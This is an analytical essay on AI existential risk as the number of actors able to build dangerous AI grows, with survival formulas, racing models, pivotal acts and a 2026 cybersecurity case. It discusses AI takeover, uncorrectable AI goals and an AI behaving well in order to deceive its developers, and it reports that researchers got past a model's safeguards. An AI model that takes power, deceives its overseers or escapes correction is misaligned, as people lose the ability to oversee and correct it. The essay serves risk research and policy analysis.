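The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much risk of extinction would be worth accepting in return for faster economic growth. They use a tree with four uncertain steps. Transformative AI (TAI), which can do every economically valuable task better than people, arrives within a chosen period with probability *p*₁. It takes over the most important decisions with probability *p*₂. Its goals are bad for humanity from the start with probability *p*₃. If its goals are good at first, there is still a probability *p*₄ that nobody can correct them when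 they later turn out to be wrong. There are two routes to disaster, and adding them gives

*p*(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄

If all four probabilities are 50%, the total is about 19%.

The tree includes one AI, though Growiec and Prettner consider the possibility that several developers build TAI at the same time. They expect differences between the systems to grow as the systems gain computing power and improve themselves, and one may eventually dominate the rest. Later actors hardly matter if that happens quickly, but if it takes decades or never happens, the tree omits a period in which each new system could bring a new danger. Growiec and Prettner note briefly that a long-lasting balance between several systems would also be bad for people.

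Human correction has to happen before the takeover, because Growiec and Prettner expect people to have no way back from one. Successful correction therefore falls under 1 − *p*₂, the probability that TAI arrives but does not take over. This branch of the tree ends with no further existential risk from AI. Yet in their review of the evidence, they argue that people could not keep control indefinitely, because motivated actors could exploit the technology's unused potential. If they are right, *p*₂ should increase with the length of the period considered, and probably with the number of actors too.

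Two people who agree on a total could also disagree widely about how more actors would change it, because the same total can depend more or less heavily on keeping control. In one of Growiec and Prettner's illustrations, TAI is certain to arrive, *p*₂ and *p*₃ are 30%, and *p*₄ is 50%, which gives a total of about 20%. Another illustration sets all four probabilities to 50% and gives almost the same total. If so many actors build TAI that one of them is certain to lose control, *p*₂ becomes 100%. The total then rises to 65% in the first illustration but only to 37.5% in the second.

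Their economic model goes further than the tree and includes a risk that changes over time. The hazard *m*(*t*) is the rate at which extinction threatens at time *t*, and the probability that humanity survives until then is

*M*(*t*) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ *m*(*s*) d*s*)

The hazard adds up over the years, and the chance of survival falls as the sum grows. Growiec and Prettner contrast this with earlier work by the economist Charles Jones, who treated the development of TAI as a single gamble. They want to allow for delayed disasters, such as side effects of an AI's actions that become lethal only after many years.

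Of the four decompositions, this is the only one with an explicit formula for risk over time. But time zero is the moment of takeover, when people can no longer correct AI. To study later actors, one could set time zero at the point when the first actor can build a dangerous system, and let *m*(*t*) depend on how many others have since gained that ability.

### Adding up different kinds of catastrophe

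The online essay *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* has a structure that would be easier to adapt. It covers catastrophes related to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities about as broad as a person's. It estimates the probability of each category of catastrophe, whether or not loss of control over AI is the cause, then estimates the chance of recovery and combines the results. Several routes can lead to disaster independently, so the total doesn't depend on every step in one long chain happening. The essay concludes that catastrophes without loss of control pose about as great an existential risk as those with it.

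A model of many actors also has to combine several routes to disaster. But the essay's method separates kinds of catastrophe, and the number of kinds stays roughly the same as AI spreads, while the number of actors grows every year. Many of those actors may be running copies of the same model, in which case it would be a mistake to treat them as separate sources of risk.

| Decomposition | Is the number of actors a variable? | Does any step depend on time? | Must correction succeed once or repeatedly? | How does it combine several actors' risks? |
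|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | No, but the text treats it as a key risk factor | One deadline, 2070 | Repeatedly in the text, with a single probability | Through the words "some" and "in aggregate" |
| Cappelen and colleagues | No, but the text discusses many separate systems | The stories must hold for a few thousand years | Repeatedly in the text, with a single probability | It describes accumulation without calculating it |
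| Growiec and Prettner | No | Yes, the hazard after a takeover | Before a takeover, with a single probability | It assumes that one AI comes to dominate |
| *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* | No, the categories are kinds of catastrophe | One deadline, 2070 | It estimates the chance of recovery after a catastrophe | It combines kinds of catastrophe, not actors |

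### What would a decomposition need?

A first estimate can reasonably leave out the number of actors. Nobody knows how likely a given company's AI is to escape control, and multiplying a guess at that probability by an uncertain forecast of the number of actors could make the estimate more detailed without making it more accurate. An overall judgement might even be better if the person making it has thought carefully about how AI will spread, but nobody else can check whether they have, or update the estimate when the forecast changes.

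To make its assumption about the number of actors explicit, a decomposition would first need to state how many actors are at a given capability level in each year. Kumar and Manning's forecasts could be a starting point for counting actors who train their own models, once the number of models is converted to a number of developers. People who run downloaded weights would need to be counted separately, because they can appear much sooner.

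It would also need a per-actor risk, meaning the chance each year that one actor's AI causes a catastrophe that nobody corrects. This risk should differ between, say, a large company under close supervision and a small group that has removed a model's safeguards. It should fall if defences improve and rise if systems become harder to control. An actor whose aligned AI helps to stop other systems could, on balance, reduce the risk.

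A decomposition would then have to combine the risks in a way that allows for common causes. If a hundred organisations run the same weights, all their copies may have the same hidden fault, or none may have it. A hundred independently trained models are more likely to include at least one that is dangerous. Carlsmith makes this point about correlation in words, but a calculation needs an assumption about how strong the correlation is.

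Finally, the model would have to include what happens after a correction succeeds. A company that catches a dangerous system may publish a repair that protects everyone, or it may fix only its own product without telling anyone. New laws may last for decades or only until the next election. Without an assumption about what follows a success, a model cannot represent the difference between one-time and continuing correction.

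Before building a full model, forecasters could give two credences for premise 5, one assuming that only five actors can build dangerous systems until 2070 and one assuming that the number grows to fifty by 2040. If the two answers are the same, the forecaster either thinks the number of actors makes no difference or has not yet taken it into account, and a follow-up question can find out which. If the answers are 30% and 60%, the usual 40% implies about a one-in-three chance that the number grows to fifty, which anyone can compare with the forecasts.

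## How does a growing number of actors change the probability of catastrophe?

Suppose that *N* actors can each build an AI system capable of taking power, and that each has the same probability *p* of causing a catastrophe that nobody corrects. Suppose also that their risks are independent, so that one actor's failure makes another's neither more nor less likely. Each actor avoids catastrophe with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them avoid it with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ. The probability of at least one catastrophe is therefore

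1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

If each of *N* actors independently has a probability *p* of 0.5% a year of causing a catastrophe, the combined risk is about 1.5% a year for three actors, 14% for thirty and 78% for three hundred. The total is close to *N* times *p* when *N* is small, then grows more slowly because it can't exceed 100%. The 0.5% is illustrative, as nobody has measured the real probability.

### When the number and the risk both change

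A single value of *N* and a single value of *p* describe only one year or one gamble. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the catastrophic risks of AI are "not one-shot". People might prevent a catastrophic misuse of AI for some time and later fail to, because the technology, the institutions or the relevant actors have changed.

To allow for this, let *N*(*t*) be the number of capable actors at time *t*. Let *h*(*t*) be the per-actor risk, written as a yearly hazard, as in Growiec and Prettner's economic model. In a very short time d*t*, the chance that some actor causes an uncorrected catastrophe is *N*(*t*)*h*(*t*)d*t*. If *S*(*t*) is the probability that the world has avoided catastrophe until then, *S* shrinks by that fraction of itself. Adding up all the short intervals from now until time *T* gives

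*S*(*T*) = exp(−∫₀ᵀ *N*(*t*)*h*(*t*) d*t*)

The integral is the cumulative risk, the sum of every actor's hazard over every year. It can be greater than 1, and the exponential converts it into a probability. In a one-actor example from Gan (2026), *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a hazard of 1% a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, so the probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−0.12), or about 11%.

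The 1% figure comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group which, according to Gan, suggested that outside assessors could hold each leading company to a maximum existential risk, for example 1% a month. If three companies all ran at that limit and their risks were independent, the probability of catastrophe within a year would be 30%, and with ten companies it would be 70%. Capping each company's risk therefore limits the total only if the number of companies is also limited.

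### Three actors, then 384

This example starts with three actors, each posing a 0.5% risk of catastrophe a year. For simplicity, the numbers change only at the start of each year, so the integral becomes a sum over years. If the number of actors stays at three, eight years contain 24 actor-years of risk, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe over that period is about 89%.

If the number of actors doubles every year, which is close to the growth in the earlier illustration based on falling training costs, there are six actors in the second year, twelve in the third and 384 in the eighth. This adds up to 93 actor-years over the first five years and 765 over the first eight. The probability of survival, meaning no uncorrected catastrophe, is about 63% after five years and 2% after eight.

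The last of the eight years carries slightly more risk than the previous seven combined. Three years without a catastrophe would be weak evidence of safety, because they cover only 21 actor-years, and the world would survive those nine times out of ten even if the actors were not safe enough for the years that follow.

The per-actor risk might fall while the number rises, for example because defences improve. If it halves each year, the two changes cancel out and the total stays at 1.5% a year. That is far better than 2% survival, but the risk still accumulates, and survival drops below one half after about 46 years. If the per-actor risk instead falls to a third of its value each year, the total is two-thirds of the previous year's, and all future risk adds up to

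1.5% × (1 + 2/3 + 4/9 + …) = 1.5% × 3 = 4.5%

Survival then never drops below about 95.6%, however long the world lasts.

| Number of actors | Per-actor risk | Survival after 5 years | Survival after 8 years | Survival in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at three | Constant | 93% | 89% | Falls towards zero |
| Doubles yearly | Constant | 63% | 2% | Falls towards zero |
| Doubles yearly | Halves yearly | 93% | 89% | Falls towards zero |
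| Doubles yearly | Falls to a third yearly | 96.2% | 95.8% | 95.6% |

If each year's risk is a constant fraction *b* of the previous year's, as in the last row, surviving forever is as hard as surviving 1/(1 − *b*) years at the starting risk. *Survival Strategies* (Eubanks, 2008) calls this number the "years at risk". Here *b* is two-thirds, so an unlimited future carries the same danger as three years at 1.5%.

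### The condition for long-run safety

The probability of survival stays above zero in the long run only if the cumulative risk is finite. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) derive this condition in *Existential Risk and Growth* for the hazard to civilisation as a whole, without dividing it among actors. If the hazard is *N*(*t*)*h*(*t*), the number of actors times the risk per actor, then the risk per actor must eventually fall faster than the number of actors rises. Stopping the growth in actors isn't enough, because even three actors whose risk never changes will eventually cause a catastrophe, though probably only after decades.

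The per-actor risk also has to fall fast enough. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, one factor in the risk grows in proportion to (1 + *t*)ᵏ while another falls in proportion to (1 + *t*)⁻². If the growing factor is the number of actors and the falling one is the per-actor risk, the cumulative risk is finite when *k* is less than 1 and infinite when *k* is 1 or more. At *k* = 1, catastrophe is eventually certain even though the total risk falls every year.

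That borderline case is a good reason not to treat the condition as a practical test. With a starting total of 1.5% a year, the probability of survival at *k* = 1 would take around 10²⁰ years to fall to 50%, far longer than the age of the universe. Assuming that we are safe whenever the condition holds is a more serious mistake, because a finite cumulative risk can still be very large. Suppose the number of actors doubles every year and the per-actor risk stays at 0.5% for five years, then falls each year to a third of its previous value. The condition holds, yet the probability of surviving forever is only 39%, compared with 95.6% if the fall had started in the second year. A forecast that safety will eventually improve therefore also needs to specify when.

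### The most optimistic actor decides

More actors would be dangerous even if they all wanted only what is best for everyone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group in which any member can take an action that affects everyone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each member estimates the action's value to the common good and acts if the estimate is positive. If the action is harmful, a single member who mistakenly judges it beneficial is enough to cause the harm.

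In their model, the true value is *V*\* and each estimate is *V*\* plus an independent random error. Let *F* be the cumulative distribution of the error, so that *F*(*x*) is the chance that the error is no greater than *x*. The probability that a member mistakes a harmful action for a good one is

*p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*\*)

and the probability that at least one of *N* members does so is again 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. Take an action with a true value of −1 and errors that follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. One member acts wrongly with a probability of about 16%. With three members, the chance that somebody acts is 40%. It reaches about half with four members and 82% with ten.

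Nobody in this model is careless, selfish or biased. As the group grows, the average estimate gets more accurate, but the highest estimate, which determines the outcome, gets further from the truth. An AI developer deciding whether a system is safe enough to deploy is in much the same position, which Carlsmith compares to an auction. If thirty developers could deploy the system and twenty-nine have decided against it, the thirtieth should take their refusal as evidence that it isn't safe enough.

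Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. Members can pool their information, although they may still disagree, and sharing may be dangerous if the information itself is harmful. A member who can't consult the others can judge the action's likely value by assuming that everyone else has rejected it. Under certain assumptions about the errors and the range of possible values, members of a group of two should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and members of a group of four only on an estimate above 1. The group can also decide together, as American microbiologists did in 1974 when they paused research on recombinant DNA until a conference at Asilomar the next year agreed on guidelines. All of these remedies get harder as the number of actors grows, because more people have to know about one another and accept the same rule.

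One objection is that unilateral action has often done good. Bostrom and colleagues concede that, judged by history, it isn't clear that deferring to the group would have made things better, but they suggest that past societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse partly made up for it. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* bases its reply on their concession. The objection is strong for leaks, inventions and unpopular ideas, but much weaker for AI takeover, because the mistakes in the historical record are all ones that people survived and could usually repair.

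### When thousands could do it

John Sotos asked what happens if the number of actors becomes very large. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2019) starts from the observation that few people have so far been able to end civilisation, whereas biotechnology may give that power to thousands or millions. The model has two parameters. *E* is the number of people or groups with the power, and *P* is the probability per year that any one of them brings about the end. The chance that the civilisation lasts *y* years is

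(1 − *P*)ᴱʸ

and its median lifetime is about 0.7/(*E* × *P*) years. This is the first row of the table above, with the number of actors and the risk held constant. For three actors at 0.5% a year, the median is about 46 years. With three thousand actors at the same risk it would be just over two weeks. To get back to 46 years, each of the three thousand would need an annual risk of one in 200,000.

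Sotos also considers a version in which the number of actors, *E*, grows, and notes that these could include machine intelligences. The result is mainly useful for showing how demanding safety becomes. A screening system that made 99.9% of people harmless would be excellent by ordinary standards but would leave a thousand dangerous people in every million.

The model assumes that *P* is constant, that actors are independent, and that near misses change nothing. Each assumption is doubtful for AI. Sotos remarks that variation in *P* shortens survival. This is true if some actors are more dangerous than others, though the effect is tiny for small risks. It is false if all actors share the same unknown *P*.

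Suppose that AI systems of a certain kind are equally likely to be safe or unsafe. The annual risk per actor is zero if they are safe and 1% if they are unsafe, so the average is still 0.5%. But after eight years in which the number of actors doubles annually, the probability of survival is 50%, instead of the 2% it would be if each actor independently had a 0.5% annual risk. The actors pose a risk only if the systems are unsafe, and in that case the first few dozen actors would have been enough to cause the catastrophe.

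### Shared causes

The assumption of independence affects the result most, and it is probably wrong for AI because developers use similar methods and many actors may run copies of the same model.

A simple way to include this is to split each actor's risk in two. Let *c* be the share that comes from a common cause, which strikes every actor at once or none of them. The rest is independent as before. The total hazard is then

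*c* × *h* + (1 − *c*) × *N* × *h*

The first part doesn't grow with the number of actors. We can now change only *c* in the earlier example, where the number of actors doubles yearly and the per-actor risk stays at 0.5%.

| Share of risk from a common cause | Survival after 5 years | Survival after 8 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63% | 2% |
| 50% | 78% | 14% |
| 90% | 93% | 66% |
| 100% | 98% | 96% |

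If half of every actor's risk comes from a common cause, the chance of surviving eight years rises from 2% to 14%. This one assumption makes a big difference, but the risk from the independent half still grows with the number of actors. Even if the common cause accounts for 90% of each actor's risk, the other 10% causes most of the danger by the eighth year. The number of actors would stop mattering only if their risks were perfectly correlated.

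Correlation has the opposite effect in Eubanks's main example, backup copies of data. Data survives if any copy does, so keeping all the copies in one building is a mistake. But the world may be lost if any one actor fails, so it is better for failures to coincide than to spread out. Eubanks also points out that in both cases, any constant shared risk, however small, eventually drives the chance of survival to zero. In the table's last row, that chance is 96% after eight years and would fall to 61% after a century.

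The calculation also holds each actor's risk at 0.5% while the correlation changes, which may understate the danger of correlated failures. If a fault appears in one copy of a model, its developer and everyone else can concentrate on that copy, but a fault that appears in ten thousand copies on the same day would divide their attention and might leave them without a trustworthy AI to help. A shared fault could therefore make correction less likely to succeed, which would raise *h*.

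### Are later actors as dangerous as early ones?

The example gives the 384th actor the same risk as the first. Later actors may well have fewer computers, less money and fewer ways to do harm. They can also copy whatever made the early systems safe. If each actor after the first three had a tenth of the original risk, the probability of surviving eight years would be 61% instead of 2%.

One reason to expect less danger from followers is that risk has two sources. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan separates the danger of using a system, which grows with time, from the danger of training a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet. A follower that reproduces an old capability adds to the first danger but probably adds much less to the second, provided that its system resembles ones people have already studied.

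Some economic models assume that later actors add no separate risk. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), all firms face a single disaster hazard generated by the frontier. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) also has a common hazard, which depends on how far the leading capability exceeds safety. In such models, an actor two years behind affects the risk only if it pushes the leaders to go faster. This simplification is reasonable only if defences keep up with old capabilities.

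Safer methods also don't spread automatically. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave its highest grade to Anthropic and failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, which come from three different parts of the world. The grades measure companies' practices and can't be converted into probabilities of catastrophe. But they suggest that a developer can build strong models for years without adopting more careful developers' practices. Assuming a tenfold reduction in risk for every later actor therefore requires better evidence than the fact that they could copy safer methods.

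### More rivals can make each actor more dangerous

The formula treats *N* and *h* as separate quantities, but an additional competitor may change how the others behave. Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models laboratories that choose how much of their computing to devote to making AI more capable. In the model, finishing earlier improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys what all of them have at stake.

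Each laboratory therefore gets the full benefit of its own speed but bears only part of the danger. In the model, it accepts another month of delay only if a month of slower development reduces the cumulative hazard by at least

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

Here *N* is the number of laboratories, *r* is the monthly rate at which they discount later rewards, *κ* measures how much arriving early improves the odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of everything at stake. The prize's share falls as laboratories join, but the whole expression rises, from 5.0% a month for two laboratories to 8.3% for three and 10.6% for four. Each laboratory therefore needs a better reason to slow down.

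Gan models the period from AI that automates software engineering to AI that surpasses the best human experts in every field. In this model, the probability of catastrophe over that period is 53% with two laboratories, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. Gan sets the hazard so that laboratories working at a given speed create the same total danger however many there are. The increase therefore comes entirely from racing, as two laboratories spend 11% of their computing on capability research, three spend 50%, and four or more spend the maximum of 95%.

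In another version, each laboratory has a fixed hazard, as in the formula at the start of this section. Individual laboratories may then slow down as more rivals join, but the total risk still rises with every laboratory added, from one to five. The percentages deserve little weight because Gan took the 75% input from the AI Futures Project's judgement. The mechanism is more believable than the numbers, and it means that *h* could rise with *N* just when it must fall for long-run safety.

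If every laboratory published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and in Gan's model they would slow to the pace they would have chosen together, with a risk of catastrophe of about 6%. Real open-weight releases are far from this ideal because they come with a lag and leave many methods private. Gan's model also leaves out foreign rivals and the thousands of people who download open weights without taking part in the race.

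### Warnings

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejects the comparison of AI development to a roll of dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how developers build their systems and how societies govern them. The hazard formula is compatible with this view, since those choices determine *h*(*t*) and people can change them when they see something go wrong.

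Suppose there are nine alarming near misses for every catastrophe, and the first near miss frightens everyone into making AI permanently safe. There is then a 90% chance that the first serious event is a near miss, so the probability of catastrophe never exceeds 10%, however many actors there are. More actors would make the first serious event happen sooner, but would not make it more likely to be a catastrophe.

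A weaker response achieves much less. If the first near miss halves every actor's risk once, and the number of actors keeps doubling each year, total risk returns to its old level after one year. After a tenfold cut, it would take a little over three years.

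## Can one early success protect against every later actor?

A one-time correction has to do more than delay the danger by a few years while the number of actors keeps growing. It could leave the world so well defended that later actors can't do catastrophic harm, give them all a safe way to build AI, or prevent them from building dangerous AI at all.

### Defences built by the leaders

Better chips and algorithms improve the leaders' models as well as everyone else's, so the leaders will usually reach a dangerous capability first and have stronger models by the time others reach it. Pilz and colleagues suggest using this lead for defence. A company whose model is good at finding software flaws could help fix them before weaker models can exploit them. Even if the best models stopped improving, large companies could run far more copies than a small group, and run them faster.

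This approach is attractive because nobody has to find the later actors or persuade them, since the old attack no longer works by the time they arrive. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that controlling which systems people build, and how far those systems spread, becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such control blocks good uses along with harmful ones. The paper calls for more work on adaptation, which it defines as reducing the expected harm from a capability that has already spread to a given extent.

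Pilz and colleagues attach several conditions. Somebody has to notice the capability in time, and a developer that tests carelessly may learn of it only after release. The leaders also need a big enough lead, which they will have over an individual but perhaps not over an authoritarian state or a rich, irresponsible company. Companies may see no profit in defending other people, in which case governments would have to pay them. Some defences need unusual legal powers, such as access to sensitive networks, permission to act without waiting for a human, or the right to read private messages.

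The defenders must also be able to trust their own AI. If advanced models are hard to control, giving one free access to a country's networks could cause the disaster it was supposed to prevent. A company that slows down to make its models safe also gives up some of its lead.

### A safe method that everyone adopts

Correction might also end if somebody discovered a way of training AI that reliably prevents power-seeking and costs nothing extra. As Carlsmith points out, nearly everyone will build safe systems if doing so is easy.

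Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, gives a good example of such a discovery. Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI and is among the most pessimistic writers on AI risk. Most neural networks once used a fairly complicated function, the sigmoid, to turn each unit's input into its output. It worked badly in networks with many layers because the signals used for training faded on the way through. The ReLU, which returns the input if it is positive and zero otherwise, is much simpler and works much better, yet researchers took decades to discover it, test it and make it popular. Yudkowsky thinks that a textbook from a hundred years in the future would contain equally simple ideas for safe AI, and that people could probably use it to build a safe superintelligence in six months, but he does not expect anyone to find those ideas in time.

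Developers adopted the ReLU without any government requiring it, because it improved their models. A safety method would spread as easily only if it had a similar advantage, or at least no drawbacks for developers. The Future of Life Institute gave several strong developers failing grades, which suggests that practices with drawbacks spread poorly.

The method would also have to keep working as models get stronger. Yudkowsky expects many problems to appear first in very capable systems, such as a system behaving well to deceive its developers. He adds that a fix that suppresses a problem at one level of ability may fail at a higher one. Open weights add a further difficulty, because people who retrain a downloaded model can make it less safe without meaning to.

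Nearly every actor would also have to adopt the method. In the earlier example, the number of actors grew from three to 384 in the eighth year. If 99% of the 384 used a perfect method, about four would not, which is more than the original three. If the total doubled again the next year and adoption stayed at 99%, about eight actors would not use it. To keep the number of unsafe actors constant, the share that refuses the method or has never heard of it would have to halve every year.

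### Stopping everyone else

Yudkowsky's own answer to the problem of later actors is what he calls a "pivotal act". The first developer with a sufficiently powerful and safe AI would use it to do one very large thing that prevents anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His example is to burn all GPUs, the chips that do most AI training. He says he doesn't advocate this; he chose it as a mild overestimate of how drastic the act would have to be.

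Yudkowsky also argues that no weak pivotal act exists, because any AI powerful enough to stop everyone else would itself be dangerous. A model that improved public debate on social media, for example, would not stop a rival laboratory from destroying the world six months later. In his view, the developer therefore has to run a system capable of killing everyone, and make it safe on what he calls the first critical try, before a competitor catches up.

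The effect of burning all GPUs might not be permanent either, so even this extreme case is "one-time" mainly in the sense that somebody makes the decision once. The people who know how to design and manufacture chips would still be alive, and they could build new factories. Unless the AI kept stopping them, the act would delay later actors only for as long as rebuilding took. If the AI did keep stopping them, it would be responsible for correction permanently, and no one could remove it from that role.

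Leaving this decision to a developer is also frightening. The developer most likely to act first is the one most confident in its own system, and that confidence may be mistaken, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. A rival state that saw the attempt coming would have good reason to sabotage the project by hacking it or attacking its data centres. Even if everything went as planned, one company or government would hold more power than anyone ever has.

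Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, described a less dramatic version in 2022, which he called the deployment problem. A careful developer with very powerful AI can do harm by deploying it before it is safe, or by waiting so long that someone less careful deploys first. Karnofsky compares this to a race through a minefield. In his account, the careful developer keeps testing for danger, chooses what to share and with whom, and, once it is fairly sure its systems are safe, deploys them quickly to strengthen defences and help monitor other projects. No single act has to end the race, so this requires less of any one system than a pivotal act does, but the careful developers have to stay ahead for as long as the defences depend on them.

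### Why later actors may keep the problem open

Yudkowsky wants something so drastic because he thinks nothing milder would deal with the actors who come next. He argues that GPUs are everywhere and that people keep improving and publishing algorithms. Two years after the leading actor can destroy the world, he expects five others to be able to as well, followed by weaker and weaker actors with smaller shares of the world's computing power. This sets a time limit for making AI safe. If all the powerful actors agreed to hold back, they would postpone the limit, but only a complete worldwide halt to hardware and software progress would remove it.

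According to this argument, building one harmless system doesn't help. Yudkowsky remarks that a sponge is perfectly safe, but having one doesn't stop anyone else from building something dangerous.

Much of this argument has held up. The cost of a fixed capability does fall quickly, and for the abilities that researchers can test, open weights have cut the wait from his two years to less than one. The leaders now publish much less about their algorithms than they did, which tends to lengthen the wait. But the argument also assumes that the level of capability at which AI can destroy the world stays fixed as the world changes, and someone could reject that assumption while accepting every claim about costs.

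The philosopher Nick Bostrom had made a more general argument in 2019, the vulnerable world hypothesis. He compared inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed, but the urn may also contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Nuclear weapons would have been a black ball if anyone could have made them at home from common materials. According to the hypothesis, civilisation is almost certain to be devastated at some level of technology unless it leaves its present condition. In that condition, states can't reliably prevent crimes, the world can't reliably solve its shared problems, and people's motives differ so much that somebody will want to cause destruction.

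Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that some possible technology would, by default, devastate the civilization that invents it. Such a technology can't be uninvented, so getting through the first few years safely would not end the danger. Bostrom's remedies, far stronger policing and global government, would have to last as long as the technology does, and they carry dangers of their own. He says the hypothesis might be true but doesn't claim to know that it is.

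Cryptography shows how a government can lose control of a technology because the technology gets cheap. In 1943 the US Navy paid about $50,000 each ($1 million in today's money) for the machines it used to break German codes. For three decades after the war, serious work on codes required special machines or costly mainframes, and the US government kept a near monopoly. In the 1970s academic researchers rediscovered and published methods that the American and British governments had developed in secret. By the early 1990s an ordinary personal computer could run those methods, and by about 2000 the attempt to restrict them had collapsed.

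That story ended well because strong encryption mainly protects people. If cheap computers had helped code-breakers more than code-makers, the same loss of control would have exposed every bank and government department to anyone with a PC. Like encryption software, AI models are expensive to create, almost free to copy and useful to many people, but it is much less certain that they also favour defence.

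One could reply that the comparison with encryption overlooks the range of things AI can do. A sufficiently strong AI could improve security at laboratories that hold dangerous models and sabotage the projects of those that refuse to cooperate, whereas no encryption program could help a government stop the spread of encryption. Falling costs alone therefore don't settle the outcome. But somebody would still have to decide to use AI in this way, against other countries' projects if necessary, and keep doing it, which would amount to a pivotal act spread over time.

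### A fixed level or a distance behind?

Most of this disagreement comes down to whether an actor is dangerous because it has reached a fixed level of capability or because it is close behind the defenders. Both views fit into one condition. Let *a* be an actor's capability, *d*(*t*) the capability of the defences that people have in place at time *t*, and *m* the lead that the defenders need in order to be safe. An actor whose AI is strong enough to do serious harm is dangerous as long as

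*d*(*t*) − *a* < *m*

If *m* is finite and the defences keep improving, the inequality eventually stops being true for any given model. Suppose defenders need a lead of one year's progress, the defences always match the frontier, and a company releases weights four months behind it. The weights are dangerous for eight months and then harmless, however many people have a copy. If defenders need a three-year lead, the weights are dangerous for 32 months. If no lead is enough, they are dangerous for good, which is the case Yudkowsky and Bostrom have in mind.

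But *d*(*t*) describes the protection a hospital or a power company has today, which may be years behind what the best model in a laboratory could provide.

The required lead also depends on the kind of harm. Some tasks are offence-dominant, meaning that an attacker can win even against a defender with more money and a better model. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a toxic agent designed with an AI that predicts protein structures. Even a defender with a considerably better model may not find a cure, because it is easier to find something that harms the body than something that reliably undoes the harm, and patients need the cure quickly. They also cite a review of how the balance between attack and defence changes as both sides invest more. The effect varied greatly between military technologies, and missiles were among those that probably favour the attacker.

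Offence dominance is a smaller problem if defenders can intervene at some point other than the attack itself. For example, someone who designs a toxic agent still has to make it. Pilz and colleagues mention controls on laboratory equipment and checks on orders of synthetic DNA, which could stop even someone with one of the best models. It is harder to think of an equivalent for an AI that needs only computers and an internet connection.

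### Using the time before a capability spreads

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, policy researcher Helen Toner takes the fixed-level problem seriously but rejects permanent restrictions as the answer. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear bomb kept falling. At first inspectors could watch the enrichment plants, but eventually anyone with enough land would be a suspect, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more invasive and less effective every year. Toner thinks trying to keep terrorists from ever getting a given level of AI would go the same way.

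Toner proposes treating the gap between frontier models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a limited time in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Preparing for hacking could mean training the operators of power grids and water systems, building the newest models into defensive software, and planning how to recover from a large attack. Preparing for biological weapons could mean screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment, developing vaccines that work against many viruses, and watching for outbreaks. Much of this doesn't involve AI. Toner counts using better AI against worse AI as one part of the strategy, but doubts it would be enough by itself.

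Delaying the spread of a capability somewhat lengthens the buffer, and Toner approves of keeping the newest models closed for months or years. Better forecasting of the capability also lengthens it, because preparation can start earlier.

Suppose a capability takes *L* months to spread to later actors and society needs *A* months to adapt, both counted from when the capability first appears. If *A* is no greater than *L*, society has adapted by the time later actors get the capability, and they find nothing to attack. Otherwise society is exposed for *A* − *L* months. If the capability takes five months to spread and society needs nine to adapt, the exposure lasts four months, and each month of delay in starting to adapt adds another. If such a capability appeared once a year, society would be exposed a third of the time.

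A finished adaptation protects against every later actor with the same capability, but the next capability requires another adaptation. Toner also warns that somebody could discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer in which to adapt.

### A test case from 2026

Computer security provided a fairly direct test of the idea in 2026. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits (working attacks on software flaws) from start to finish without human help. Because it expected other models to gain the same ability, Anthropic restricted access to the model and gave trusted defenders a head start through a programme called Project Glasswing. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*,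 written for Anthropic, that those defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in important software.

The head start lasted between four and five months. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August, and its weights were public by early September. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts in one set of tests, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's broader cyber index, described earlier, puts GLM-5.3 somewhat further behind. Fasano and colleagues also got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in this conclusion, but Epoch AI's researchers, who have no such interest, met no refusals when they later used the model to attack a browser.

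Some defenders used the time well. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April after getting access to Mythos Preview. It had fixed about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* credits both better models and the company's improved methods for directing them and filtering out false alarms. An organisation that had not developed such methods would probably have achieved less with a strong model. Anthropic reported in May that a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of patches, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before.

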